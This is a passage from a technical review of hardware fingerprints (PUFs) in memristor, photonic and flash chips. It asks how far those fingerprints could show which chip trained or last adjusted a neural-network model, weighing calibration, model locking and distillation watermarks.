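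This also makes one security result hard to explain. Zhang and colleagues trained three machine-learning methods on up to 2 million challenge-response pairs, and none predicted new responses better than chance. But the readout they describe sums a fixed current for each selected column and compares the total with a fixed value. Logistic regression, one of the three methods, normally learns such a rule easily.

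### Accurate programming against fingerprinting

Woo, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tunable stochastic memristors for energy-efficient encryption and computing*, point out that security requires unpredictability while computing generally requires predictability. In an AI accelerator, each cell must hold the conductance that represents its weight. A single pulse is too imprecise to set it, so controllers usually apply a pulse, read the cell, and repeat with a slightly stronger pulse until the cell reaches its target. Park and Kim used this method in their switching tests, with set pulses that rose from 0.8 to 2.4 volts in steps of 40 millivolts and a target current of 8 microamperes.

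A calculation with invented figures shows what this does to a fingerprint. Suppose a group of cells has a target of 50 microsiemens. After a single pulse, their conductances scatter around the target with a standard deviation of 10. With write-and-check, the controller stops once a cell is within 1 microsiemens of the target, which leaves a standard deviation of about 0.58. Read noise is 0.3 microsiemens in both cases, or 0.6% of the target. If each bit comes from comparing two cells, and the enrolment averages enough readings to be nearly free of noise, the bit error rate is approximately

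p = (1/π) arctan(σ_noise / σ_variation).

The share of wrong bits is about 1% after single pulses and about 15% after write-and-check. After write-and-check, a 256-bit response would have 39 wrong bits on average, and the threshold of 40 from the earlier example would reject the right chip about two times in five. If the bits are independent, raising the threshold to 80 would solve this, with a false acceptance rate of about one in a billion. Deriving a secret key from the response is not feasible, because even a 10% error rate leaves very little secrecy after error correction.

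A verifier might still recognise an accurately programmed chip by direct comparison, as long as its weights don't change. The verifier would have to compare cells with equal targets or subtract the intended weights first. Otherwise the response would mostly reflect the neural network, which any other chip could also hold.

One way around the conflict is to keep the fingerprint in cells that do no computing. In *Using Preformed Resistive Random Access Memory*, Garrard, Hardy and colleagues (2025) used cells that had never formed a filament and limited the voltage to 1.5 volts so that none would form. Their circuit passes a small current through a cell on each of two chips and compares the voltages. After they excluded about a third of the cells as too noisy, and then about 12% of the pairs as too similar, 0.03% of the response bits were wrong. Across seven PUFs, the average between-chip distance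 was 50.0%. They suggest placing such a PUF in an unused part of a neural-network chip's memory. Training wouldn't change those cells, but none of the training computation would pass through them, so the fingerprint would identify the chip without showing what the rest of it had done.

Another approach is to authenticate and compute on the same memristor platform. In April 2026, a team led by the University of Hong Kong (HKU) announced Co-Located Authentication and Processing (CLAP). According to HKU (2026), CLAP can run small neural networks and several kinds of signal processing, and it improved energy efficiency 146-fold over conventional designs. In the main demonstration, it compressed heart recordings with a reconstruction error of 18.67% and authenticated the device with an area under the curve of 99.46%, which is the probability that a randomly chosen genuine attempt scores higher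 than a randomly chosen false one.

If the scores of genuine and false attempts followed normal distributions with the same spread, that percentage would correspond to an equal error rate of about 3.6%, far above the 10⁻⁶ that Sarantoglou and colleagues regard as adequate. Combining several independent challenges would lower the rate. CLAP is still closer to what a training verifier needs than a PUF that only authenticates, because it uses physical differences between memristors for identification and also computes with memristors.

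### What stays when the weights change

Even accurate programming leaves some differences between two chips. The table lists the main ones and what happens to them when the chip writes new weights, leaving aside drift and ageing.

| Difference | Effect on the output | After new weights |
|---|---|---|
| Residual programming error | Shifts each weight slightly | Mostly changes |
| Vacancies that a reset cannot remove | Makes a cell tend toward higher or lower resistance | Stays, but write-and-check partly hides it |
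| Transistor mismatch | Changes the voltage or current at a cell | Stays |
| Amplifier and converter offsets | Shifts or scales a whole column | Stays until someone recalibrates the chip |
| Stuck cells | Fixes a weight at the wrong value | Stays |

The stable differences in the surrounding circuits may not contain much information. Chuang and colleagues found that transistor mismatch had little effect on their cells during a reset, because the transistors operated in a range where their own resistance was low. Converter offsets provide at most a few numbers per column, and calibration is meant to remove them. Garrard and colleagues, whose chips had clearly different average readings, cancelled these differences before comparing cells.

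Stuck cells are more informative. Ten of them at random positions among 1,024 could form about 2⁷⁸ patterns. But good manufacturing leaves few stuck cells, and Park and Kim had none at their best temperature. The positions may also not be random, since Garrard and colleagues saw some neighbouring cells fail together.

The most promising source is the filament. Chuang and colleagues studied whether a memristor PUF can replace its key by rewriting its cells, which would require each new pattern to be independent of the old one. They measured 1,024 cells through 1,024 set and reset cycles each. Typical resistance differed less between cells than a single cell's resistance varied between cycles, so the differences between cells were easy to overlook, but they did not average out over many cycles. With one fixed threshold for the whole array, the cell with the highest median resistance gave a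 1 about 13% of the time, and the cell with the lowest did so about 88% of the time.

They traced this to the vacancies that a reset cannot remove, and simulated several PUF designs using a model fitted to the measurements. If rewriting produced a truly new pattern, the old and new responses would differ in about 50% of their bits.

| How the cell produces a bit | Simulated distance after a rewrite |
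|---|---|
| Comparing its resistance with the array's median after a reset | 41.5% |
| One weak set pulse, meant to switch half the cells | 40.1% |
| Weaker set pulses, repeated until half the cells have switched | 34.4% |
| Two cells in parallel, of which the faster one switches | 30.8% |

Chuang and colleagues concluded that true reconfigurability might be unachievable with this kind of memory. The same result helps anyone who wants to recognise a chip after a rewrite. With the first method and a response of 1,024 independent bits, the rewritten chip differs from its enrolled response in about 425 bits, and another chip differs in about 512, with a standard deviation of about 16 in both cases. A threshold of 468 gives false acceptance and false rejection rates of about 0.3% each. With the parallel method, the rewritten chip differs in only about 315 bits, and a threshold of 415 puts both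 rates below one in a billion.

Enrolling each cell's usual response over many writes would reduce the error rates further. Here, cycle-to-cycle variation replaces read noise in the formula above. A distance of 41.5% between two single writes implies that cycle-to-cycle variation is about 1.7 times as large as device-to-device variation. With enrolment over many writes, the expected distance falls to about 33%, and both error rates fall below one in ten million. These estimates rely on the simulated distances and assume that cells vary independently.

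Working PUFs already use this persistence. In *Concealable physically unclonable function chip with a memristor array*, Gao, Lin and colleagues (2022) built a hafnium-oxide chip that can hide its fingerprint and later recover it without bit errors. According to Woo and colleagues, the chip hides the fingerprint by switching every cell to the low-resistance state. The pattern must therefore survive in the shape of the filaments while all cells appear to hold the same value. Woo and colleagues list a between-chip distance of 50.52% for this design.

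*A Highly Reliable Dual-Mode RRAM PUF With Key Concealment Scheme* (2025) uses parallel set operations, the method with the strongest persistence in Chuang and colleagues' simulations. The array reproduces the key from lasting differences in how readily its cells switch. The key need not stay in the cells, so the array can do other work when the key isn't needed, which the researchers tested with a logic operation. With additional processing, the PUF remained reliable from −25°C to 125°C.

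Other experiments seem to show that rewriting erases the old pattern. Woo and colleagues, who used copper-telluride electrodes, report no dependence on history after a full set and reset. But they reconfigured only one array of 16 cells, twice. The resulting 48 comparisons between old and new bits have a standard error of about 7 percentage points, which is too large to distinguish 50% from 41.5%. Zhang and colleagues have better evidence for their magnetic chip, whose responses differed by 49.31% on average across ten rewrites, but they used a different voltage each time. Their experiment therefore does not show how similar two writes at the same voltage would be.

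Whether a fingerprint survives a write also depends on the write's strength. In Woo and colleagues' cells, a partial reset at −3.5 volts hid the pattern, and a later pulse restored it without errors in all ten cycles. A full set at 3.5 volts followed by a reset at −4.0 volts produced a new pattern. Small weight updates during training might therefore preserve more of a fingerprint than erasing and rewriting the whole array, although none of these experiments involved training.

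Write-and-check brings different cells to the same conductance, but some cells need more pulses than others, so a log of the pulses applied during training could contain some of the device-to-device variation that is missing from the final weights. In an experiment on ten cells that Chuang and colleagues cite, the probability that a 1-volt set pulse failed differed by 30 to 40 percentage points between cells. Cells with more leftover vacancies switch sooner, so on average they should need fewer or weaker pulses. Researchers would have to test whether the variation in a pulse log is enough to identify a chip.

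## Fingerprints from photonic circuits

Writing new weights into a memristor array disturbs the filaments that carry its fingerprint. A photonic mesh avoids this problem because its fingerprint comes from manufacturing errors in its waveguides, the channels that guide the light. Its weights are phases, which small heaters set by warming the waveguides, and changing the heater settings does not change those errors as long as the chip's temperature is steady. But operators who want accurate results measure the errors and correct for them, which hides part of the fingerprint from the chip's outputs.

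### From a narrow waveguide to a wrong phase

A light wave's phase advances faster along a wide waveguide than along a narrow one, because more of the light runs in the dense core. The effective index measures this. Smith and Strain (2025), in *Robust Physical Encryption and Unclonable Object Identification in Classical Optical Networks*, simulated a silicon nitride waveguide 1,000 nanometres wide and found that narrowing it by 1 nanometre lowers the effective index by 0.0002. Over a length L, an index change Δn shifts the phase by

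Δφ = 2π Δn L / λ,

where λ is the wavelength. For a 750-micrometre arm and a wavelength of 1,550 nanometres, the shift is 0.61 radians, or about a tenth of a full cycle. A width error of 0.1% in one arm of an interferometer is therefore easy to see. The same error in both arms cancels out.

Sarantoglou, Tzekas and colleagues (2026), in *Quantum-Secure Physical Unclonable Function enabled by Silicon Photonics Integrated Circuits*, measured such errors on a chip with waveguides of the same width and heaters 750 micrometres long. The total phase in one interferometer is

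φ = φ_0 + π V² / V_π²,

where φ_0 is the built-in phase, V is the heater voltage and V_π is the nominal voltage for a shift of π. They raised the voltage on each of 15 interferometers until one exit went dark, which happens at a total phase of π. The required voltages ranged from 7.0 to 8.6 volts. With a V_π of 7.8 volts, the built-in phases ranged from +0.61 to −0.68 radians, equivalent to an average width difference of about 1 nanometre between the arms.

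More gradual variation in waveguide width or thickness probably contributes more to the phase error than roughness of the waveguide walls, which Sarantoglou and colleagues name as the dominant cause. The published measurements they cite put the roughness at 0.5 to 3 nanometres, with bumps 50 to 150 nanometres long. Bumps that short mostly average out over 750 micrometres, so even the roughest walls should leave a phase error of only about 0.07 radians. The formula also counts any difference between heaters as part of φ_0.

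### One interferometer, then many

With ideal 50-50 splitters and an input power P_in, the power at one exit of an interferometer is

P = P_in cos²((φ_set + φ_0) / 2),

where φ_set is the phase from the heater. The rest of the light leaves by the other exit. The table gives the output in milliwatts for an input of 1 milliwatt.

| Phase from the heater | No built-in phase | φ_0 = 0.1 | φ_0 = 0.61 |
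|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.910 |
| π/2 | 0.500 | 0.450 | 0.214 |
| π | 0.000 | 0.002 | 0.090 |

A built-in phase of 0.1 radians barely changes the output when the interferometer sends all the light one way, but changes it by 10% when the light should split evenly. A verifier therefore learns most from settings near an even split.

Errors compound when light passes through several interferometers. With a 1-milliwatt input, three in a row, each set to pass half the light, should deliver 0.125 milliwatts. If each has a built-in phase of +0.1 radians, they deliver 0.091, or 27% less. Phase errors also add up along a path. Ten independent errors of about 0.1 radians each typically add up to about 0.1 × √10 = 0.32 radians. If that beam then interferes with an error-free beam of equal power, an exit that should receive half the light gets only about 34%. Unlike in a crossbar, where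 each cell adds its own error to the column current, one interferometer's error in a mesh changes how much the others affect the output.

A larger mesh does not necessarily give a better fingerprint, because most of it may receive little light. Arnal Martínez and colleagues applied random phases to a hexagonal mesh of 72 interferometers and found that exits on the far side received about a thirtieth of the power of those next to the input. They then reserved 8 to 12 interferometers to carry the light to the centre and spread it evenly. Six of these form a ring, in which the first lets out a sixth of the light, the second a fifth of what remains, and so on, so that each lets out the same amount. This reduced the variation in average power with distance to 2 decibels, a factor of about 1.6.

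They also report that the Shannon entropy of the response rose from 1.95 to 3.48 bits, out of a possible 4.75. This figure measures how evenly the light spreads over the 27 exits, but it is a poor measure of how hard the response is to guess. A mesh that sent equal power to every exit would score the full 4.75 bits even if every chip did the same.

### Linear light and a detector that squares it

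Pappu's epoxy token is complex because light can take a huge number of paths between its glass spheres. Pavanello, O'Connor and colleagues cite 2.37 × 10¹⁰ uncorrelated challenges for the original set-up in *Recent Advances in Photonic Physical Unclonable Functions* (2021). Reading the token requires a laser, a camera and very precise alignment.

Scattering is nevertheless linear. The light field from two beams together is the sum of the fields from each beam alone, so a matrix U of fixed numbers describes the whole token. Researchers have measured such a matrix for a sample 18 micrometres square. An illuminated area A has N = 2πA/λ² independent light patterns at wavelength λ. At 633 nanometres, that sample has about 5,000. One square millimetre has about 16 million, and its matrix has about 2.5 × 10¹⁴ entries. The token's protection against this kind of copying comes from its size.

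A light detector adds some non-linearity because it measures power, which is the square of the field:

P_k = |Σ_j U_kj E_j|².

Here E_j is the field at input j and P_k is the power at detector k. Multiplying out the square gives only terms in single inputs and in pairs of inputs. With six inputs, 36 numbers are enough to predict one detector's reading for any combination of input beams.

A programmable mesh is harder to describe when the challenge is a set of heater phases instead of a set of beams. If light passes through the mesh only once, the output power varies with each phase φ as a + b cos φ + c sin φ, where a, b and c depend on the other phases. With ten phases, the full expression can have 3¹⁰ = 59,049 terms. But a much smaller number of built-in phases, splitting ratios and losses determines all their coefficients, so the response is less complex than it would be if each coefficient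 were independent.

### Cavities, rings and couplers

One way to add complexity is to keep the light in the circuit longer. Grubel, Bosworth and colleagues (2017), in *Silicon photonic physical unclonable function*, used a silicon disk 30 micrometres across with a slice cut off its edge. Light bounces chaotically inside it, so tiny differences in shape have a large effect on the output. The researchers also used pulses strong enough to change the silicon's optical properties as they passed through. The matrix U then depends on the challenge, so measuring it once is no longer enough. When they raised the pulse energy from 28 to 134 picojoules, the shape of the output spectrum changed.

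One research group made two copies of each of six designs, side by side on one piece of silicon. The responses of two copies of the same design differed in nearly 50% of their bits, about as much as the responses of different designs. After enrolment, the group dismantled and rebuilt the whole apparatus, which included a pulsed laser, a pattern generator, fibre amplifiers and a programmable filter. Two days after enrolment, a cavity's responses differed from the enrolled ones in about 10% of their bits. According to Pavanello and colleagues' 2021 overview, the same group later tested 12 copies of one silicon cavity and 10 copies of one made from amorphous silicon, which is more strongly non-linear. Neural networks had more trouble predicting the responses at higher pulse energies.

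A microring is a small loop of waveguide next to a straight waveguide. Light of the right wavelength circles the loop many times before leaving, so the output mixes the current signal with earlier ones. The detector then multiplies these signals together. *Security layers and related services within the Horizon Europe NEUROPULS project* (Pavanello, Marchand and colleagues, 2023) describes a PUF made from an array of microrings. It takes challenges at 25 gigabits per second, and responses from different devices differ by close to 50%. Its readout needs a telecom laser, a modulator and photodiodes. The project plans to put such a PUF on the same chip as a photonic AI accelerator. Like a PUF in unused memory cells, it would identify the chip without taking part in the computation.

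Smith and Strain built an interferometer with four rings between its arms and tested 20 nominally identical devices. On average, keys from different devices differed in 47.0% of their bits, and keys from the same device differed in 9.8%. The keys can be up to 225,000 bits long, but the distances between devices had a standard deviation of 4.2 percentage points, as expected from only about 140 independent bits, which is still enough to tell 20 devices apart.

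In simulations for *Pseudo-Random Generator based on a Photonic Neuromorphic Physical Unclonable Function* (2024), adding rings brought the distance between chips closer to 50% but also made each chip less repeatable. The simulated distances were 46% between chips and 22% within a single chip.

Mahdian, Taheri and colleagues, in *Hardware assurance with silicon photonic physical unclonable functions* (2024), used couplers in which two waveguides with corrugated walls exchange light at certain wavelengths. To make each copy come out differently, they drew corrugations and holes smaller than 60 nanometres, the smallest size the factory could reliably make. They made five copies of each design on one chip and reported distances for two designs, with repeat measurements 11 days apart. The midpoint between the largest within-chip distance and the smallest between-chip distance was above 20%. They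 measured the couplers' spectra but only modelled the authentication system, which would need a multi-wavelength laser, a modulator and a three-bit converter.

### How many chips researchers have compared

*Scalable and CMOS compatible silicon photonic physical unclonable functions* (Bin Tarik, Famili and colleagues, 2022) reports the largest of these tests. Two factories each made 28 copies of an interferometer whose corrugated waveguides follow a pattern that never repeats. The researchers measured all 56 devices at 25°C and again about two days later at 30°C. Responses from different devices had an average correlation of 0.07, compared with 0.74 to 0.78 for responses from the same device. A correlation threshold of 0.25 separated every same-device comparison from all 3,080 comparisons between different devices.

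This is good evidence that the devices differ, but it cannot support the estimated cloning probability of less than 10⁻³⁰, which comes from extending a fitted curve far beyond the data. Zero failures in 56 genuine attempts is also compatible with a false rejection rate of up to about 5%. Bin Tarik and colleagues found the same average correlation within a factory as between factories, presumably because the devices were already almost uncorrelated. Mahdian and colleagues, however, expected copies from different factories to differ more than neighbours on one chip.

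The table compares the main experiments. Two of them compared only a single device's responses to different challenges. Many photonics papers call this an "inter-Hamming distance" too, but it doesn't measure whether another chip would respond differently. The speckle experiment is from *Photonic Pseudo-Random Number Generator for Internet-of-Things Authentication* (2020). The percentages for the 2022 interferometer are converted from its correlations.

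| Design | Devices tested | Distance between | Distance within | Readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chaotic cavity, 2017 | 12 (two each of six designs) | Near 50% | About 10% after two days | Pulsed laser, pattern generator, amplifiers, filter |
| Waveguide speckle, 2020 | 1 | 46.9%, challenges only | 6.9% | Laser, light modulator, camera |
| Non-repeating interferometer, 2022 | 56 | About 46% | About 12% | Tunable laser |
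| Interferometer with four rings, 2025 | 20 | 47.0% | 9.8% | Tunable laser, oscilloscope |
| Mesh of 15 interferometers, 2026 | 1 | 46.3%, challenges only | 2.6% | Fixed laser, power measurement |
| Mesh of 72 interferometers, 2026 | 2 | 50.0% | 4.9% | Swept laser, detectors on the chip |

Few studies have tested several fabricated photonic chips, and the larger ones used circuits built only as fingerprints. The best recent comparison of programmable processors that could also run a neural network covers two chips. Sarantoglou and colleagues calculated an error rate as low as 10⁻¹⁴ for their quantum protocol, but they simulated the rival chips. The simulation gives each rival its own random built-in phases, which omits the common phase profile that Arnal Martínez and colleagues found on their two processors. Other recent work uses different sources of variation. KAUST's *Chaotic VCSELs enable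 ultrafast photonic PUFs for dynamic authentication* (2026) describes keys generated from the chaotic light of small lasers, and the 2025 accelerator of Sarantoglou and colleagues uses its trained weights as the response.

The 50.0% for the two processors depends on a more detailed readout than the 26-bit responses discussed earlier. Arnal Martínez and colleagues swept the laser across 168 wavelengths over half a nanometre and compared neighbouring groups of four wavelengths at each of 27 exits, which gave 1,107 bits per challenge. Each comparison uses only one exit, so it cancels any tendency for that exit to receive more or less light on every chip. The largest within-chip distance was 22.1% and the smallest between-chip distance was 43.0%, so a threshold between them gave no errors. But a verifier would need a laser that can sweep in steps of 3 picometres, which an accelerator running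 at a fixed wavelength would not otherwise need. The 26-bit version works with a fixed laser and the processor's own detectors. *Reconfigurable Integrated Optical Interferometer Network-Based Physically Unclonable Function* (2020) had already used a similarly simple readout, with heaters to set the challenge and a row of photodiodes to measure the response.

### What calibration hides

To calibrate a mesh, the operator finds each interferometer's built-in phase and subtracts it from the phase the heater should supply:

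φ_set = φ_wanted − φ_0.

The interferometer that goes dark at 7.0 volts has a built-in phase of 0.61 radians. The nominal setting for an even split is 5.5 volts, but at that voltage only 21% of its light leaves by the chosen exit. The corrected setting of 4.3 volts gives the intended 50%. An ideal interferometer gives the same output at 5.5 volts, so the output no longer distinguishes the two. The waveguide has not changed, but the difference now appears in the heater voltage and the operator's calibration table.

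A phase correction cannot remove every difference. If both splitters in an interferometer divide the light 52 to 48, one exit always receives at least 0.16% of the light, whatever the heater setting. Losses in the waveguides and differences between detectors also remain.

Arnal Martínez and colleagues measured how much these other differences matter. They added the phase differences between their two processors to the first one's settings, so that both should have the same total phases. The distance between the processors' 26-bit responses fell from 44.5% to 29.1%, still about ten times the within-chip distance. They conclude that built-in phases account for about a third of the difference between the chips, and splitters, losses and detectors for the rest.

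Better calibration could probably reduce the remaining 29.1%. Any error in the measured phases would add to it, and the researchers corrected only the interferometers that received the challenge, not those that carried light to the centre. An operator could also measure the detectors' sensitivities and correct for them in software. A training record that contains only calibrated outputs may therefore carry little of the chip's fingerprint.

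A verifier can bypass the correction by choosing the heater voltages directly. Two chips that receive the same voltages have different total phases, whatever their calibration tables contain. But the operator can use the table to help predict the response. The manufacturer may have a copy too, since the processors Arnal Martínez and colleagues used came with calibration data for each chip, relating the current in every heater to the phase it produces.

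## Trained models that carry the marks of one chip

Calibration removes a chip's manufacturing errors from its outputs and records corrections for them in a table. Similarly, if an analog chip takes part in training, the model's weights adapt to its particular errors, so the finished model contains some information about the chip. A verifier might hope to find that information and conclude that the chip trained the model.

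There are three claims to keep apart here:

- **Works only here**: the model performs well on this chip and badly on others.
- **Last adjusted here**: someone fitted the model's final weights to this chip.
- **Trained here**: this chip did the computing that produced the model.

Only the claim "trained here" would support a training record. A long training run on a single analog chip can make all three claims true at once, so they are easy to confuse. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton coined the term "mortal computation" in 2022, according to *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (2024), and it refers only to the first of the three. Experiments show that one claim is often true when another is false.

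### Weights learned behind a photonic processor

In 2025, Sarantoglou and colleagues used a photonic processor to clean up a signal from a 25-kilometre optical fibre. The signal carried 32 billion symbols per second (32 gigabaud), with two bits in the phase of each symbol. Different wavelengths travel through glass at slightly different speeds, so neighbouring symbols smear into one another. Correcting this smearing is called equalisation.

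The processor, a commercial mesh of interferometers, acted as a filter that let through one slice of the signal's spectrum. A photodiode measured the output light. A digital equaliser then estimated each symbol from a weighted sum of neighbouring samples. A computer chose the weights using 10,000 known symbols and tested them on another 45,000.

The interferometers' built-in phases affect the shape of the filter, and the best weights depend on that shape. The weights can therefore serve as a PUF response, with the heater phases as the challenge. The chip needs no separate fingerprint circuit because its normal operation produces the response.

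The researchers recorded the output at 125 phase settings, 60 times each. One filter does not capture enough of the signal, so they combined recordings from several settings to emulate parallel filters. Three filters, or "nodes", allow 317,750 combinations of settings. About half of these (157,642) got fewer than 1.25% of bits wrong, an error rate that standard error correction can handle. The best got about one bit in 100,000 wrong, or roughly a single error in the whole test.

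The researchers converted the weights into 256-bit keys and compared them. With three nodes, 3-bit precision and a phase threshold of 0.6 radians, the equal error rate was 2 in 10 million. Two nodes gave too little variety, and a fourth added too much noise. The mesh passed only about 1/180 of the light, which made single recordings noisy, so the result also depended on averaging five recordings, which is unusual in telecommunications.

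The abstract gives a lower error probability, below 10⁻⁸. The difference probably comes from the phase threshold, the smallest phase difference between the settings the researchers compared. A higher threshold excludes the most similar settings, which lowers the error rate. The researchers tried thresholds from 0 to 1.2 radians, and the abstract's figure presumably belongs to one above 0.6. Both figures come from curves fitted to the measured distances. The within-chip curve was fitted to 35,400 comparisons among repeated recordings of 20 challenges, far too few to observe an error rate of 10⁻⁷ directly.

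All these comparisons used one processor, with different settings standing in for different chips. This substitution has a physical basis, because changing the heater phase affects the light in the same way as changing the built-in phase. But Sarantoglou and colleagues required a minimum difference of 0.6 radians, and a verifier comparing real chips cannot leave out the similar ones. On the two processors that Arnal Martínez and colleagues measured, corresponding built-in phases differed by only 0.53 radians on average. Differences in splitters, losses and detectors would also help to separate real chips, so the true error rate could be higher or lower.

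If the result holds between chips, the weights are good evidence that a model was last adjusted on a particular chip, but weaker evidence that it was trained there, because the processor only filtered the light and a computer fitted the weights afterwards. Someone with an accurate software model of the filter could calculate nearly the same weights without the chip. Engineers already make such models to improve training. In *A compact butterfly-style silicon photonic-electronic neural chip for hardware-efficient deep learning* (2021), researchers trained a neural network on measurements of their photonic chip to predict the chip's response, then used this network in place of the chip to train the weights.

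Enrolment is also harder than for an ordinary PUF. Sarantoglou and colleagues point out that a different fibre length or signal format would produce different weights, so a verifier would have to train on the same task with the same chip to learn which weights to expect. This takes 10,000 symbols, or about a third of a microsecond of signal, for this equaliser, but would mean repeating the training run for a large AI model.

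### A flash-memory network that depends on its chip

In *Model‐Inversion‐Resistant Physical Unclonable Neural Network Using Vertical NAND Flash Memory*, Park, Koo and colleagues (2026) made one layer of a neural network out of a chip's manufacturing variation. Flash memory stores data as trapped electric charge. A normal erase in their scheme uses 6 volts and removes the charge from every selected cell. At 3 volts, some cells lose their charge and others keep it, mainly because doping depth differs between the vertical strings of cells. The resulting patterns differ between chips by an average distance of 48.7%.

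The network uses this pattern as a layer of fixed weights, and the other layers adapt to it during training. When the network is idle, the chip can hide the pattern by overwriting the layer with a uniform value, and another weak erase restores it. Accuracy stayed stable for up to 10,000 such cycles.

The usual training method, backpropagation, sends error signals backwards through the network, which the wiring of commercial flash memory does not allow. Park and colleagues therefore chose the forward-forward algorithm, which needs only forward passes. Each layer adjusts its weights so that its "goodness", the sum of its squared outputs, rises for examples with correct labels and falls for examples with false ones.

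They designed this method to run on the chip but trained the network in a software simulation. They measured how cells in commercial SK hynix chips respond to programming and erasing, then used those measurements in a simulated network with four hidden layers of 500 neurons each.

In the main test, the network, whose second layer was chip-specific, sorted heartbeats from electrocardiograms into five classes with about 80% accuracy. When the researchers replaced that layer with another chip's pattern and kept all the other weights, accuracy fell to about 20%, which is what guessing would give if the five classes were equally common.

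This dependence on the chip came from the network's design, and some versions lacked it. In one version, the chip-specific layer output only ones and zeros. When that layer was second, third or fourth in the network, swapping in another chip's pattern barely affected how well the network recognized handwritten digits, because the first layer had already done most of the processing. A network can therefore include one chip's fingerprint and still work almost as well with another's.

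The heartbeat network is strong evidence that a model that works on only one chip was not necessarily trained on it. An ordinary computer did all the training and needed only a measurement of the chip's pattern, yet the final weights fitted that pattern so closely that the model failed with another chip's.

### The Peking University memristor chip

A chip from Peking University shows the same separation on fabricated hardware. In *Physically unclonable memristor-based compute-in-memory chip for secure AI*, Chen, Han and colleagues describe the 28-nanometre chip, which has 576 kilobits of memristor memory and also classifies heartbeats into five types. Two digital keys scramble the signs and values of the stored weights. A third, analog key comes from chip-to-chip differences in the threshold voltages of the transistors next to the memristors.

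The analog key works because of how the chip stores its weights. Each memristor is in series with a transistor, so the current depends on both. The controller applies write-and-check to the whole cell, so the memristor compensates for its transistor.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a cell should pass 10 microamperes but its transistor lets through 5% less than designed. The controller compensates by setting the memristor about 5% high, at 10.5 microamperes. If a thief copies that setting to a chip whose corresponding transistor lets through 5% more than designed, the cell passes about 11.1 microamperes, an error of 11%. Chen and colleagues made such errors larger by choosing gate voltages and conductances at which the current is very sensitive to the gate voltage. A shift in a transistor's threshold affects the current in much the same way as a change in gate voltage.

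Even if an attacker has both digital keys and all the encrypted weights, a copy on another chip achieves less than 40% accuracy. This result applies to copied memristor settings. The developer, who has the original weights, could presumably get a working model on another chip by repeating the programming procedure.

Chen and colleagues first trained the model offline, with simulated device noise to make it robust. They then transferred the weights to the chip layer by layer, tuning the network to the hardware as they went. It is largely true that the stored model works only on that chip, and it was last adjusted there, but most of the training took place elsewhere.

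### Why a close fit to one chip hurts on others

Bashir, Behera and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-chip transfer in quantum photonic neural networks*, derived how much a model loses when it moves from the chip it fits to another one. Let ℓ_0 be the average squared error on real chips when the settings were chosen for a perfect chip. Let f be the share of this error that retuning for one particular chip can remove. If the manufacturing errors are small, the average squared error after retuning is

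- (1 − f) ℓ_0 on the chip itself,
- (1 + f) ℓ_0 on another chip of the same design,
- f ℓ_0 on a perfect chip.

Retuning a model for one chip reduces its error there but increases it by the same amount on other chips, where the corrections act as additional random errors. If retuning removes half the error, the model's error is three times as large on another chip as on the one it was tuned for. In simulations of a small photonic network, retuning removed nearly all the error on the chip used for training. At one level of variation, the relative error was about one in a million on that chip and 13% on others.

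A verifier could therefore test which chip a model was last adjusted on by running it on several candidate chips and looking for the one with the smallest error. The verifier would have to measure the outputs precisely, because a model can assign the right labels even on a chip it wasn't fitted to. In a simulated task of telling genuine banknotes from forged ones, models fitted to a single chip averaged above 99.5% accuracy on other chips at moderate levels of variation. At the highest level, their accuracy fell to 67.9%.

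A model trained on one chip may also work well on other hardware. In *Bulk-Switching Memristor-based Compute-In-Memory Module for Deep Neural Network Training*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained LeNet, a small image-recognition network, running the forward passes on a memristor chip. A digital processor calculated and accumulated the weight updates, and the chip rewrote a memristor only when its accumulated update passed a threshold. After 13 passes through the data, the network correctly recognised 97.73% of handwritten digits.

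Wu and colleagues report that models trained this way can run on other chips without retraining, because they learn to tolerate hardware errors. Their memristors were also unusually uniform, since the current runs through the bulk of the material instead of a thin filament, so the weights had less variation to adapt to. A verifier who identified the training chip by a model's poor performance on other chips would fail to link such a model to the chip that trained it.

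### Marks put in on purpose

A developer can also tie a model to a chip deliberately. Doing so gives a clearer signal than accidental adaptation, but even less information about where training took place.

Dorfmeister, Ferrarotti and colleagues (2026), in *A PUF-Based Approach for Copy Protection of Intellectual Property*, encrypt some of the weights in a finished model. For each chosen weight, they send the PUF a random challenge and combine the response with the weight using XOR, as in the fuzzy extractor. The right chip gives the same responses again, so a second XOR restores the original weights exactly, while the different responses from another chip produce wrong weights.

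The method was tested on four small networks with a simulated PUF. Encrypting just 5% of the weights in one layer substantially reduced accuracy. A network that judged whether film reviews were positive or negative did no better than guessing once 10–20% of the layer was encrypted. The method works with any pre-trained model, so a developer could train a model on digital chips and then lock it to an analog chip. The model would work only on that chip, but it would be false to say it was trained or last adjusted there, because the decrypted weights contain nothing specific to the chip.

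Dorfmeister and colleagues contrast this with an earlier method by Zhao and others, who measured the errors of a particular memory module and trained a network to work with them. The network had to be trained separately for each module, so its weights adapted to the hardware, but the training needed only a list of the module's errors.

Both kinds of protection are meant to stop thieves who don't have the right chip. Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues (2024) state this assumption in *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* and say that their locks do not protect against someone with physical access to the authorised hardware. A verifier of training records, however, faces a suspect who owns the chip and has the original weights, so a lock designed to stop thieves may not stop that suspect.

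Other marks are meant to survive when a model is copied by distillation, which means training a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a "teacher". Lyu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware-Rooted PUF Fingerprinting for Device-Level Traceability in Knowledge Distillation*, add a small PUF-derived pattern to the teacher's raw scores for each class. In the simplest version, a key bit k_i changes the score z_i to

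z_i + ε (1 − 2k_i),

where ε sets the strength of the mark. Suppose the scores for three classes are 2.0, 1.0 and 0.5, the key is 011, and ε is 0.1. The marked scores are 2.1, 0.9 and 0.4. The first class still wins, but a student that learns from many such outputs also picks up the pattern. To find it, the owner compares the student's scores with the teacher's unmarked ones. A neural network estimates the key from the differences, and the owner then looks for the closest key in a list of enrolled devices.

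When a small image classifier learned from a larger one, a mark with a strength of 0.05 led to the wrong device in about 44% of cases. At 0.10, the owner identified the right key every time, and the small classifier's accuracy was 70.83%, compared with 70.81% without a mark. In a separate test on an image encoder, every key could still be recovered after 50 more rounds of training on the original kind of data, but only about 90% could be recovered after 50 rounds on a different dataset.

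The keys came from a real PUF on a programmable chip, whereas an earlier version of the work, *PDF* (2026), used simulated ones. But Lyu and colleagues cut all the "device" keys from one chip's 1,024-bit response, so the experiment did not measure how well the method separates different chips. The mark indicates that the student learned from outputs carrying a certain device's key, but the student itself could have been trained on any hardware, so the mark supports none of the three claims.

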